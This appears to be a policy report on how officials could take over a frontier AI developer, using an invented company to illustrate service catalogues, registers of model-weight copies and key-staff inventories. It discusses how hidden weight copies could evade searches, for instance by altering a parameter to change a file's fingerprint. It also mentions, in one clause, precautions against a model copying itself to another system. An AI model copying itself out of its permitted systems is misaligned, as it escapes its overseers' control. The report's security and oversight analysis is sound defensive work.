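| Operation | Result of the test | What should happen in a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Model access for hospitals, government and infrastructure | Critical function, if customers could not switch in time | Continue; if computers run short, cut off less urgent customers first |
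| Safety classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) and misuse monitoring | Critical shared service, under the added condition | Continue whenever the model runs; if that is impossible, restrict or stop the model |
| Security operations | Critical shared service | Continue without a gap, and secure against insiders who no longer need access |
| Training runs | Not critical, since outsiders do not yet depend on an unfinished model | Stop after saving a checkpoint, and secure the checkpoint |
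| Internal research agents (AI systems that write code and run experiments for the developer) | Not critical, unless they also maintain live services | Stop by default, and secure their passwords and keys |

Stopping a training run is the most debatable of these choices. The next model may be the developer's main source of future revenue, which would make training a core business line in banking terms, and a government that wanted the most capable model might prefer to finish training it. Rented chips also cost money while idle. However, engineers can resume from a good checkpoint, so a pause gives officials time to decide.

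Research agents are harder to classify because their duties can expand. An engineer might create an agent to test code and later let it restart failed servers. If officials then stopped all research agents on the first evening of a takeover, the servers would stay down the next time they failed. A developer should therefore classify each agent by what it has permission to change rather than by the team that created it.

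### One hospital's request

Suppose a hospital's software sends a doctor's notes to Quillon, the invented developer, and asks for a summary. The request depends on six components:

| Component | What it does | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Checks the hospital's access key and usage limits | The service stops for new requests |
| Router | Chooses a model and a group of servers | The service stops |
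| Safety filter | Scores the request, and later the answer, for signs of misuse | The service either stops or runs without this safeguard, depending on a setting |
| Model servers | Run the model on specialized chips | The service stops; losing only some of them slows it down |
| Cloud region | Houses the other components in a group of nearby data centers | The service stops, unless another region has spare chips and a copy of the weights |
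| Logging | Records requests, answers and errors | The service continues, but staff lose the records they need to detect and investigate misuse |

Engineers can set the service to refuse requests when the safety filter does not respond ("fail closed") or to let them through unchecked ("fail open"). Failing open lets the hospital keep using the service during a brief fault, and a developer might reasonably choose it for trusted customers. Quillon's catalogue should record the setting for each group of customers and who can change it.

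An official who checked only whether customers were getting answers would miss a filter that had stopped blocking requests or a log that had stopped recording them. To detect either failure, every minute Quillon could send itself a harmless test request that the filter is supposed to block. If the model answers, the filter is not working, and if the request is missing from the log, the logging has failed.

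A bank-style catalogue entry for the filter would contain much more than its row in the table. It might show that Quillon Inc. employs the four engineers who maintain it, that Quillon Compute rents its servers, and that an outside company supplies examples of new kinds of misuse. It would also give that company's notice period and name a possible replacement for each engineer.

Some dependencies would not show up in a trace of the request. Quillon's servers use digital certificates to prove their identity to one another, and these expire on fixed dates. If the only person who renews them leaves during the takeover, the service will still work on Monday but will stop some weeks later, when the certificates expire.

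### Rapid change, AI agents and a few large suppliers

Banks change their systems too, but an AI developer may change its models, filters and routing every week. If it updated its catalogue only once a year, the UK's minimum, the catalogue could fall some 50 changes out of date. The UK rule also calls for prompt updates after material changes, but someone would have to decide each week which changes were material. DORA's timetable adds a further delay. In March 2026, Irish firms filed registers describing their position on December 31, 2025. If the annual cycle continues, those will still be the latest on file in February 2027, almost 14 months after the date they describe.

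AI agents do not fit the banks' staff database, because an agent has no legal employer and cannot be offered a retention bonus. Its entry would need to name the model it runs on, the systems it can change, the keys it uses and the person responsible for it. The model is the most important of these because if officials stop a model they think is dangerous, every agent that runs on it stops too, perhaps including the agents that watch for intruders. A developer should know in advance which of its own operations would fail if it switched off each of its models, and how staff would do that work by hand.

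Outside suppliers are a weak point even for firms that regulators watch closely. The first annual overview under DORA covered 3,383 major technology incidents reported by financial firms, according to XBRL International's *First DORA incident reports reported on* (2026). Nearly a third stemmed from dependence on other companies, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer that rents most of its computers is probably at least as exposed to supplier failures.

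The UK has started to supervise some of the largest suppliers directly. *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the four companies came under financial oversight on July 13, 2026. That oversight is meant to protect the financial system, so it does not show whether an AI developer could keep its models running after losing one of these suppliers.

The banks' field for an "alternative service provider" could make an AI developer seem better prepared than it is. Another cloud company may own suitable chips but have none free, or may use a different kind of chip, so that engineers would have to adapt the software. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move off xAI's computers would cost Anthropic billions of dollars. The entry would be more useful if it included how many chips the alternative provider has reserved for the developer and when engineers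 last ran the model on them.

### Keeping the map current

A developer could generate much of the catalogue from live systems instead of asking staff to update it once a year. In request tracing, a common technique, software gives each request a number and records the components that handle it. Thousands of traces together show which components depend on which others in practice. Cloud accounts can list the servers in use, and deployment records show which version of each program is running.

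However, traces do not include contracts, the engineer who knows how to repair the router, or a backup system that has carried no traffic this month. They also cannot show that one customer is a hospital's emergency department and another is a game. Staff who write a catalogue by hand can include all of this, but their beliefs about the system may not match what is actually running.

The Single Resolution Board's approach suggests a mix of automatic updates and staff review. Its guidance expects a catalogue to draw regular updates from "golden sources", meaning the authoritative system for each kind of data. A developer could generate the list of components and connections every day, and have staff review priorities, contracts and substitutes every three months. It could also alert staff whenever live traffic passes through a component missing from the catalogue. This would catch an omission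 within hours, whereas an annual review might leave it in place for most of a year.

An automatic map has two weaknesses in a takeover. If the only copy is on the developer's servers, officials could lose it just when a data center fails or staff stop cooperating, so someone would have to keep a recent copy elsewhere. The map also covers only the systems that engineers have connected to it, and a team could leave out a whole cluster, by accident or on purpose. Cloud bills offer a partial check, since a developer that pays for 100,000 chips but has only 80,000 on its map should explain the difference.

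A regulator supervising only a handful of frontier developers could also examine each map much more closely than the European authorities could examine 947 registers. It could pick a component and ask the developer to predict, using only the map, what would fail without it. Engineers would then switch off that component in a test copy of the system. A wrong prediction would reveal the kind of omission that the DORA trial's 116 checks could not detect.

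## A register of model weights and checkpoints

A service map shows which systems are running a model today. It can easily miss a copy that no customer is using, such as last month's backup or a version a researcher made for one experiment and forgot. An official who only wants to keep a service going needs just one good copy and a spare, but an official who wants to secure or stop a model needs to know about every copy, because someone could restart the model from any of them. A weights register would therefore list idle copies as well as running ones.

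### Where the copies come from

Most copies exist for ordinary engineering reasons. Training a large model can take months on thousands of chips, some of which fail. Engineers regularly save checkpoints so that they can go back to the last good one. They later delete many of these but keep some to study how the model developed or to restart from an earlier point.

After training ends, engineers make other versions of the model from the final weights. A compressed version stores each weight less precisely, so it needs less memory and costs less to run. A fine-tuned version has had extra training for a particular purpose. Some kinds of fine-tuning change all the weights and produce another full-size copy, while others produce a small add-on file that works only with the original. Engineers also keep backups of important files.

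Serving customers creates more copies. A large model runs on a group of chips that work together, and each group loads its own copy into memory. A developer running a model on 200 groups has 200 copies in memory, and usually more in nearby storage so that a group can restart quickly.

Some copies are on computers that belong to other organizations. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. That arrangement may have changed, but it shows that a partner can have a developer's most sensitive files. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) considers five settings in which developers need to protect weights: training, research, internal use, public access over the internet, and "on-premises" deployment, where another organization runs the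 model on its own computers. A government agency that runs a model on a classified network needs a copy inside that network, where few of the developer's staff could check it.

### How large the copies are

A copy's size is the number of parameters, meaning the individual numbers that make up the weights, multiplied by the storage each one takes:

size = parameters × bytes per parameter

A model that stores each parameter in 8 bits needs one byte per parameter. The table applies the formula to a model with one trillion parameters. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, and a petabyte (PB) is 1,000 terabytes.

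| Copy | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed 8-bit version for serving customers | 1 | 1 TB |
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| Full training checkpoint | About 14 | 14 TB |
| 90 retained checkpoints | About 14 | 1.26 PB |

A checkpoint is much larger than the weights alone because it also includes what the training software needs to resume training. In a common arrangement, each parameter takes 2 bytes for the 16-bit weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 8 for two running averages used to calculate its next adjustment. Other arrangements need more or less. Someone who only wants to run the model can discard 12 of these 14 bytes, so a late checkpoint contains a usable model and needs as much protection as the finished one.

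A.X K2, developed as part of a South Korean government project, is a real model of roughly this size. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives it 688 billion parameters, so an 8-bit copy would take 688 GB, a 16-bit copy about 1.4 TB, and a checkpoint at 14 bytes per parameter about 9.6 TB. The model uses only 33 billion of its parameters at a time, because it sends each piece of text to a few specialized blocks, called experts. Different text needs different experts, so a working copy has to include them all. An inspector who counted only the parameters in use at one time would expect an 8-bit copy to take 33 GB, about a twentieth of its actual size.

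These sizes affect what officials could do in the first days of a takeover. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second link, an 8-bit copy of the trillion-parameter model would take about 13 minutes to transfer, and the 90 checkpoints would take almost 12 days. Officials could move a serving copy to a safe place on the first evening. Unless they had much faster links, they would have to guard the checkpoint archive where it was, so they would need to know beforehand which buildings to send people to.

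### The registry in the EU's code of practice

The EU has a closer counterpart to a weights register than the access logs in the American framework. Its AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, with stricter rules for the most advanced models, which the law describes as posing "systemic risk". Providers can show that they comply by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the EU published in July 2025. One goal in its security appendix is "accountability over all copies of stored model parameters across all devices and locations". To achieve this, a developer keeps a secure internal registry of every device and location where it stores parameters. The appendix also calls for alerts when someone copies parameters to a device the developer does not manage.

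The registry covers "unreleased" parameters, which presumably include the weights of a model that the public can use only through the developer's service, since the developer has never released the files. The appendix deals with temporary storage separately, so it is debatable whether the registry also covers copies in the memory of running servers, which an official trying to stop a model would most need to find.

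A developer does not have to apply the security measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for security, because a thief would gain little by stealing such a model, but it can cause problems in a takeover. A hospital might still depend on an exempt model, and an official who wanted to keep it running, or to count its copies before stopping it, might find no entry for it in the register. As downloadable models improve, more of a developer's older models will become exempt. The duty to apply the measures also ends when the developer publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them.

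Samwald and colleagues also let a developer replace the registry with another measure that achieves the same goal, as long as it explains the choice to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees these rules. Signing the code is voluntary. As of April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter. It did not list Meta, DeepSeek or Moonshot AI. A company that has not signed can show in another way that it protects its models, and that might not involve a registry.

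The AI Office does not routinely receive the registry. A developer normally gives the office a report on its security measures by the time it puts a model on the market, and generally updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models. Officials would learn from the report that a registry exists and perhaps how it works, but the developer does not have to include the list of locations. The developer may also remove passages if a national security law requires it, and these could be the ones about copies on classified networks.

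The code has carried more weight since August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with additional questions for providers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests covered cybersecurity, among other subjects, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They may well have covered the registries too, but this is unconfirmed.

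None of these powers would put a European official in control of a copy of the weights. The Commission could fine a developer for a poor registry or order a model off the EU market, and every copy could still be on servers in another country.

### Security advice and proposals for national registries

Keeping track of copies is also standard security advice. RAND describes five levels of security, each designed to withstand stronger attackers than the level below. At level two, a developer keeps weights only on servers and either prevents staff from making copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. RAND explains that researchers may copy weights to another server to work on them and leave untracked copies behind. It recommends gathering all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems, because a thief can target the worst-protected copy however well the developer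 guards the others. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time.

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They largely agreed about levels one and two and disagreed much more about the higher levels, so tracking copies seems fairly uncontroversial. Many also believed that organizations already had many of the lower-level measures in place, but this was an impression, not the result of an inspection, and companies are less likely to know about an untracked copy than about other kinds of failure.

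A separate RAND list of security controls recommends a central inventory of models in "production" (live use), which would leave out checkpoints and most research versions. The same list recommends regular backups to protect the developer against losing the model. This conflicts somewhat with the advice to keep copies few and centralized, because each backup gives a thief another target. The possibility of a takeover is another reason to keep at least one backup where the developer's own staff could not quickly erase it.

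Governments could also keep registries themselves. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, proposed national databases of frontier models to help regulators understand what companies are building and enforce rules on them. Developers would register a model before releasing it to the public, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would include:

- the developer's details and the model's size;
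- the computing power, hardware and data used in training;
- a description of the model's design and functions;
- a description of the security around it; and
- the results of the developer's own tests.

The fields that McKernon and colleagues list in their summary do not include the number or location of a model's copies. An official who consulted such a database would learn that Quillon's newest model had a trillion parameters, but not which buildings held its weights. The timing would also cause problems, because a developer could use a finished model internally for months before releasing it, and a government might want that model more than any other. To reduce the burden on developers, the proposal would let them maintain entries for only the most capable models in each family, so a compressed or specialized version might not appear.

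These omissions are reasonable for a database meant to inform regulation, and McKernon and colleagues wanted it to require as little as possible from developers. The US Federal Select Agent Program, one of their comparisons, is closer to what a government would need for a takeover. It regulates dangerous germs and toxins. Organizations disclose which of these they handle and who has access to them, and inspectors check the answers.

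### What an official would need in each entry

A register that serves a developer's security team well may be little use to anyone else. Suppose an entry in Quillon's register reads "q5-final, east-14, vol 7". Quillon's engineers know this means the final weights of the newest model, on a particular storage system in a particular data center. An official would not know what city the data center was in, which of Quillon's four companies rented the building, or whom to call.

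A register for a receiving authority would therefore need plain names and addresses. As with the service catalogue, someone outside the developer would need a recent copy of it. The register would have to include model copies held by partners and customers, which the developer's own software cannot scan. The table gives an invented entry for one backup of Quillon's newest model.

| Field | Example | Why it matters |
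|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | A code of 64 characters, calculated from the files | Shows whether anyone has changed the copy |
| Lineage | 8-bit version of the final weights, which came from checkpoint 88 | Shows which other copies may have the same flaw |
| Location | Storage system 7, in a British data center rented by Quillon Research | Tells officials where to go and which country's law applies |
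| Custodian | A named engineer at Quillon Research, and a deputy | Gives officials someone to call |
| Encryption-key holder | The security team at Quillon Inc. in the US | The copy is unreadable without the key |
| Permitted uses | Backup only | Makes it suspicious if the copy is answering customers |
| Last verification | November 28, 2026: the fingerprint matched and a test run succeeded | Shows how much officials can rely on the entry |
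| Needed to run it | Model code, tokenizer, safety filters and eight chips with 144 gigabytes of memory each | The weights do nothing by themselves |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from every byte of the copy, using a standard method called cryptographic hashing. Changing even one of the trillion parameters produces a completely different code, so if today's code matches the one in the register, the copy is almost certainly identical to the original. The calculation is practical even for large archives, since at 10 gigabytes per second, software could read a 1 TB copy in under two minutes and all 90 checkpoints in 35 hours.

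Fingerprints are much less useful for finding copies that are missing from the register. Compressing or encrypting the weights changes their fingerprint. Anyone who wanted to hide a copy could also change its fingerprint by altering a single parameter, with no noticeable effect on the model. Searchers therefore have to look for signs that are harder to disguise, such as very large files or unusually heavy network traffic.

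Lineage helps officials work out which copies a problem affects. If investigators discover that someone tampered with the training data before checkpoint 60, then checkpoint 88 is suspect, and so is every version made from it. Without lineage, officials would have to treat all the copies as suspect or test them one by one. The lineage field should also mark any version with few or no safeguards, since it would be one of the most dangerous copies to lose. Samwald and colleagues expect developers to give testers access to such a version if one exists, because it shows more clearly what the model can do.

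The last row matters more than it may seem. According to RAND, a thief with the weights needs only computing power and the model's design, and might be able to work out the design from the weights. An official who has to provide a safe public service also needs the tokenizer and the safety filters. The tokenizer turns text into the numbered pieces a model works with. A.X K2 has a vocabulary of 163,840 such pieces, and with another model's numbering, its input and output would be gibberish. The safety filters are on the list because the model can run without them.

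Verification should include a test run of the copy, because a matching fingerprint doesn't show that anyone can run it. Engineers would load the copy onto a separate set of computers, using only the items in the entry, and give it a fixed set of questions to compare its answers with those on record. The answers might differ slightly on different chips, so the engineers would need to agree in advance on an acceptable difference. If the test failed because a program was missing, they could add it while the people who wrote it still worked at the developer. Some of what engineers know will never be in any file, and a later RAND report treats a developer's research insights as a separate thing to protect.

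A developer that expected a takeover might be tempted to rewrite its register. For sensitive actions such as opening the weights, RAND recommends records that staff can add to but not edit, and a register could work the same way. The developer could also send the receiving authority a daily fingerprint of the whole register. If someone later deleted an old entry, the fingerprints would no longer match, but the authority could not use them to check whether the entries were accurate to begin with. The authority would still need the register itself on the day of the takeover, and a list of every location where the weights are stored would be valuable to a thief.

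### Estimating how many copies the search missed

A developer with 90 checkpoints, a backup of each, 200 stored copies for its servers and a few dozen research versions has more than 400 copies to track. Any search will probably miss some, but the developer can estimate how many with a method ecologists use to count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If most of the second catch is marked, the first catch probably included most of the fish in the lake.

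Suppose Quillon's security team searches its storage systems for files that look like weights and finds 400 copies. Separately, an outside firm uses network and cloud logs to trace each large transfer to its destination and finds 360 copies. The two lists share 320 copies.

The log search found 320 of the 400 copies that the storage search had found, or 80%. If it was equally good at finding all the others, its 360 copies are 80% of the total, and the total is 450. The general formula is:

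estimated total = (copies in search A × copies in search B) ÷ copies in both

The estimated total is 400 × 360 ÷ 320 = 450 copies. The searches found 440 different copies (400 + 360, minus the 320 that both found), so about 10 remain unseen. Chance affects which copies each search finds, so with the usual margin of error the number unseen is between about 3 and 17.

If Quillon's register lists only 430 copies, the searches have found at least 10 that should have been on it, and staff can ask how each one came to exist. If the next pair of searches suggests 60 unseen copies instead of 10, either the searches have become worse or people are making copies faster than anyone records them.

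The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent, meaning that a copy missed by one is no more likely than any other copy to be missed by the other. This is often untrue even when nobody is hiding anything. An old research cluster might be disconnected from the storage search and have no surviving logs, so both searches would miss every copy on it. Their lists would then overlap more than those of independent searches, and the estimate would be too low. If the two searches find exactly the same copies, the formula gives zero unseen copies. An inspector should treat such a match as a reason to check whether both searches looked in the same places.

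The method cannot account for copies that someone has deliberately hidden from both searches. Suppose an employee has put 30 copies on drives, disconnected them and locked them in a cupboard. The search results are still 400, 360 and 320, so the estimate is still 450, although the true total could be 480. The results would not reveal the error, because the formula only estimates the number of copies that the searches had some chance of finding. Somebody who knows how the searches work can choose a place that neither one covers. Employees are not the only risk. A partner might keep a copy after its contract ends, and the EU code includes precautions against a model copying itself to another system.

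Testers can learn a little about how well a developer's searches would find hidden copies by planting decoys. An authority could place 20 harmless files that resemble weights around the developer's network and count how many the searches find. If they find only 12, the developer needs to improve its searches. Finding all 20 is weaker evidence that the searches work, because a determined insider might hide copies more inventively than the testers did. At level four, RAND calls for a similar test in which testers try to get weights out of the company.

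### Why nuclear accounting does not carry over

Nuclear inspectors have a better way to detect secret removals. A plant measures how much material it has at the start of a period, adds what arrives, subtracts what leaves, and compares the result with what is there at the end. If it started with 100 kilograms, received 20 and shipped 30, it should have 90. If inspectors weigh only 88, two kilograms are missing, or somebody measured or recorded something wrongly. Inspectors can spot the problem without knowing who took the material or where it went.

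This works because a kilogram of plutonium can only be in one place. Copying a model, however, leaves the original in place, with its size and fingerprint unchanged. If a thief duplicated all 440 copies that the two searches found, an inspector who then checked every one of them would find nothing missing.

A developer can imitate the nuclear method only by controlling how copies are made. If every authorized copy has to go through one system, the developer can check that system's log against the copies it finds. The number of copies at the start, plus copies made, minus copies deleted, should equal the number found. A mismatch would reveal that an authorized copy had gone missing or that a search had turned up an extra one. The check would not reveal a copy that somebody made outside that system and took away. This is why the advice to gather weights onto a few monitored systems is important,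 since it leaves fewer ways to copy them out and makes the log more likely to be complete.

Limiting how fast data can leave those systems would also help. If a system with a 1 TB copy could send out no more than one gigabyte an hour, stealing the whole copy would take almost six weeks, giving the security team time to notice. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about such limits: some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. A limit on network traffic also would not stop someone from removing a drive from the building.

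A register can therefore prove that the listed copies exist and are intact, if someone independent checks them, but it cannot prove that there are no others. Such a register is enough for an authority that wants to keep a service running, because it needs only a few trusted copies. An authority that wants to secure a model would know which copies to guard and could reduce the risk of new ones by cutting access quickly, but it should not assure anyone that the weights had never left the company.

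The register gives an authority that wants to stop a model a list of copies to shut down, but the list may be incomplete. Monitoring computers as well as files would catch some of the unlisted copies, since a hidden copy is harmless until somebody runs it. Serving millions of people from a hidden copy would take a great many chips, and somebody would probably notice the electricity bill or the rental contract. Smaller-scale use would be harder to detect, because the eight chips in Quillon's entry together have enough memory for a 1 TB copy and could fit in a single server.

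## Key people, working processes and unwritten knowledge

A government could hold every copy of a model and all the software that runs it, yet be unable to repair the service when it broke. It would also need some of the people who built the service, or instructions good enough to replace them. Bank authorities have the same problem, so they have banks identify their most important staff in advance.

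### What a bank records about its key people

The FDIC (2024) set out the main American requirements in its rule for insured banks. Key personnel include anyone with an essential role in an important business line or critical service, and anyone whose knowledge may matter when the FDIC resolves the bank. They may work for a sister company or an outside supplier. The bank must:

- give each person's title, function, location, business line and legal employer;
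- explain how it decided who was key;
- recommend a way to keep them during a resolution, with particular attention to those most likely to leave at once; and
- list their benefits, such as health insurance and pensions, and the company that sponsors each one.

The benefits matter because staff may get their health insurance through a parent company that is itself bankrupt by then.

An AI developer's list should include a possible replacement for each person, as the Single Resolution Board's staff database does, although the rule does not require one.

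In June 2026 the FDIC proposed changing these requirements. Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Proposes Overhaul of Resolution Planning Rule for Insured Depository Institutions* (2026) says banks would have to flag "dual-hatted" staff, who work for both the bank and another company in its group, because split roles can complicate efforts to keep people. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Redline current regulation 360.10 and resolution planning rule text*, which compares the old and new texts, suggests that banks would no longer have to explain how they chose their key people or recommend a way to keep them. The FDIC probably doesn't need that advice, since it already has its own usual approach.

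### The offer to Silicon Valley Bank's staff

The FDIC took control of Silicon Valley Bank on Friday, March 10, 2023. Late that day it emailed the staff an offer of 45 days of work at one and a half times their salary, according to Reuters' *Silicon Valley Bank staff offered 45 days of work* (2023). The bank had 8,528 employees at the end of 2022. An FDIC spokesperson told Bloomberg (2023) that asking employees to stay is "standard practice" and one of the first things the agency does after taking over a bank.

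The bonus was modest: an extra half pay for 45 days is about 6% of a year's salary, or roughly $12,000 for someone earning $200,000. It suited a resolution that would last a few weeks. Another American bank, First Citizens, bought the business 17 days later.

The buyer, First Citizens, then lost 42 of the failed bank's bankers to HSBC on April 9, according to the complaint described in American Banker's *First Citizens sues HSBC for stealing SVB staff, secrets* (2023). That was 30 days after the FDIC's email, within the original 45 days, though the sale may have changed the terms. Finextra reports First Citizens' claim that HSBC had "short-circuited" the long and expensive process of launching a commercial bank. First Citizens had an interest in making the loss sound serious, but the hiring shows that a buyer can do little to keep people who have a better offer.

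A bonus based on salary would work less well at an AI developer, where shares can make up most of an employee's wealth. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 and is due shares worth $4 million. Under the FDIC's terms, the bonus would be about $25,000, while a takeover might make the shares worthless. A retention plan would have to protect the shares, or replace them with cash, for a bonus to make much difference. It might also have to cover legal costs, since Wingtech's lawsuit over Nexperia shows that people who help carry out a takeover could face claims abroad.

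### Counting who can do each task

Job titles are a poor guide to what people can do. Of two "research engineers", only one may have ever restarted a large training run. An AI developer's inventory would therefore work better if it started from tasks and listed, for each one, the people who had done it and the written procedure for it. No known rule requires such an inventory, so the table shows an invented one for Quillon, with its eight key people labelled A to H.

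| Task | People who can do it | Count | Written procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a failed training run | A, B | 2 | Covers hardware faults only |
| Operate the computing clusters | C, D, E | 3 | Complete; a new employee followed it last month |
| Run safety evaluations on a new model | B, F | 2 | Complete, but only its two writers have used it |
| Detect intruders and cut off their access | D, G, H | 3 | Complete; the team rehearses it every three months |
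| Renew the servers' digital certificates | D | **1: train a deputy** | None |

The table flags the certificates because only D can renew them. Losing B is a less obvious risk. No task depends on B alone, but if B left, training and safety evaluations would each depend on one person.

Training one deputy can more than halve the risk that a task is left with nobody to do it. Suppose each of the eight has a one-in-five chance of leaving in the first month, independently of the others. The chance that at least one task is left with nobody to do it is then about 26%. A single training session in which D teaches C to renew the certificates would reduce it to about 12%.

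Deputies help much less if many people leave. If each person has a one-in-two chance of leaving, the risk is 69% without the extra training and 57% with it. People who object to a takeover may also persuade one another to leave. Their decisions would then not be independent, and both sets of figures would be unreliable.

The inventory has to be read alongside the entity matrix. A and B are researchers at Quillon's British subsidiary, so an American authority that controlled only the American companies would have nobody who could restart a training run. The June directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models, and a similar order covering staff might also exclude some of the people on the list.

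Written procedures can replace people for some tasks. For a failed training run, the procedure might be:

1. Find out whether the fault lies in a chip, the network, the storage or the training itself.
2. Choose the last good checkpoint and compare its fingerprint with the register.
3. Replace any faulty machines and load the checkpoint.
4. If the training itself went wrong, decide what to change. Engineers might skip a batch of data, for example, or make smaller adjustments to the weights.
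5. Watch whether the model now improves at the rate it did before the failure.

A capable engineer from another company could probably manage most of this. The fourth step is hard because choosing the right change requires experience with earlier failures that may have looked similar but had different causes.

Many banks also make staff in sensitive jobs take two weeks off in a row, to expose frauds that someone has to conceal every day. Quillon could use the same rule to test its deputies. It would show, for example, whether F could run the safety evaluations while B was unreachable.

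### Know-how that no single file contains

The larger gap is in research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), examines how developers could protect the techniques and know-how that make their models better or cheaper. These "algorithmic insights" include ways to train a model, improve it after the main training, and run it efficiently.

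Model weights are files that a developer can gather on a few guarded systems, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A single training recipe may exist in all of these, and can take anywhere from a few sentences to tens of thousands of lines of code. Officials who seized every computer would get the code and documents, but might not learn why the researchers chose one method over others they had tried.

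Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal this knowledge, in nine categories. Most come from RAND's earlier work on model weights. Six are specific to know-how, such as drawing secrets out of an employee in conversation or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts in the study were most concerned about human routes like these. The list also includes "military takeover", so a developer's security team might treat the arrival of officials as an attack.

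The study reuses the five security levels from RAND's work on model weights. Level one is meant to stop an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000. Level five is meant to stop the most important operations of the most capable states, with about 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice. The top two could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. All five rest largely on expert judgment, since nobody has tested them against real attacks on developers.

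The main defence at every level above the first is compartmentalization, which means giving people only the knowledge they need for their own work. This conflicts with training deputies. A technique known to ten people gives a spy ten people to approach, but the company can lose a technique known to only two if both resign. The study is about keeping secrets and deals with keeping knowledge available only where the two overlap, so it does not resolve the conflict. Quillon might compromise by assigning two or three people to each task and spreading the tasks among more staff, so that nobody would be in B's position.

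An inventory can list who has know-how and where the related records are, without describing the know-how itself. A useful entry might read: "Why we stopped using the older data filter: B ran the tests; results in the March log; F attended the review." An official who read it would know whom to ask and where to look. If B and F had both resigned, the official could still read the log, but it might contain only the test results and not the reasons for dropping the filter.

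AI tools could recover some of the rest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant with access to most of a developer's code may reveal restricted information to unauthorized employees. During a takeover, the same access could help incoming engineers. They could ask the assistant why a program worked as it did, and it could search years of code and messages for an answer. The assistant could not find reasons that nobody had written down, and it might invent plausible ones.

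### Would the state acquire a depreciating asset?

A good inventory is little use if the takeover drives away the people it lists. jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that coercion would make them leave. jhallard wrote the essay after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February 2026.

The essay describes an invented dispute in which the government demands an existing model, then the newest one, then a version with its trained refusals removed. The company eventually gives in, but its staff stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork, so the new version takes twice as long as usual. Three or four important researchers resign within a month, which forces other teams to reorganize. Investors become alarmed, and the government rescues the company in return for seats on its board.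 Classified work then divides the staff into those with security clearances and those without. By the end, the government controls a company that has fallen behind its competitors.

jhallard uses the phrase "depreciating asset" for the government's first gain, access to an existing model, because competitors would overtake it within about three months. The phrase fits the whole company at the end of the story equally well.

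Every step is plausible, but the conclusion holds only if most of them happen. The essay's best real example is Meta, which hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars and still had not caught up. That suggests a successful team is hard to reassemble once it has broken up. But Meta's recruits came willingly, so the example isn't evidence of how people behave under coercion.

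A closer test came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days, most employees had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back in less than a week. Evidently, the staff of a frontier developer can organize well before a 45-day retention offer would expire.

However, the employees got what they demanded, so nobody found out how many would have left. They could have continued their work at Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and already had computers and rights to OpenAI's technology. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of employee shares, which the crisis had put at risk. People who objected to a government takeover on principle might be more determined to leave. But if the government took over several developers at once, employees would have fewer places to continue their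 work.

The speed of progress supports jhallard's view more clearly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the computing power language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a team that stopped improving its methods would after one year need almost three times as much computing power as its competitors to match their performance.

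The computing power that developers use to train frontier models has grown even faster, by about fivefold a year, according to the same study. If researchers resigned, a government that held the chips would still have something they need. This weakens the argument somewhat, although other well-funded developers would presumably be glad to hire the researchers.

A seized model would also lose value as free ones improved, unless the government could improve it too. jhallard estimates that within a year it could be behind what capable hobbyists run on their own computers. A government that seized an unreleased model might stay ahead for longer, but to keep a lasting technical lead it would need the researchers as well as the weights.

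### How many people each aim needs

Many takeovers would not require the research talent needed to keep developing frontier models. A seized model would summarize a hospital's notes just as well after a rival released a better one. Securing weights or stopping a model requires even less research talent.

A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. If Quillon needs someone on duty for each of four jobs (model servers, safety filters, security and data centers), it needs about 20 people. Specialists for unusual faults might bring the total to a few dozen. If 60 of its employees were qualified, the service could keep running if most of them left, as long as those who stayed covered all four jobs. In jhallard's story, by contrast, losing three or four researchers is enough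 to slow the whole lab.

Stopping a model could take fewer people still, if they included those who held the access keys. Securing the weights would take a larger group for a short period, because guards and security engineers would have to cover every important location at once. That need might ease over time, since a thief gains less from stealing a model once an equally good one is freely available, unless the stolen model has a dangerous ability that the free ones lack.

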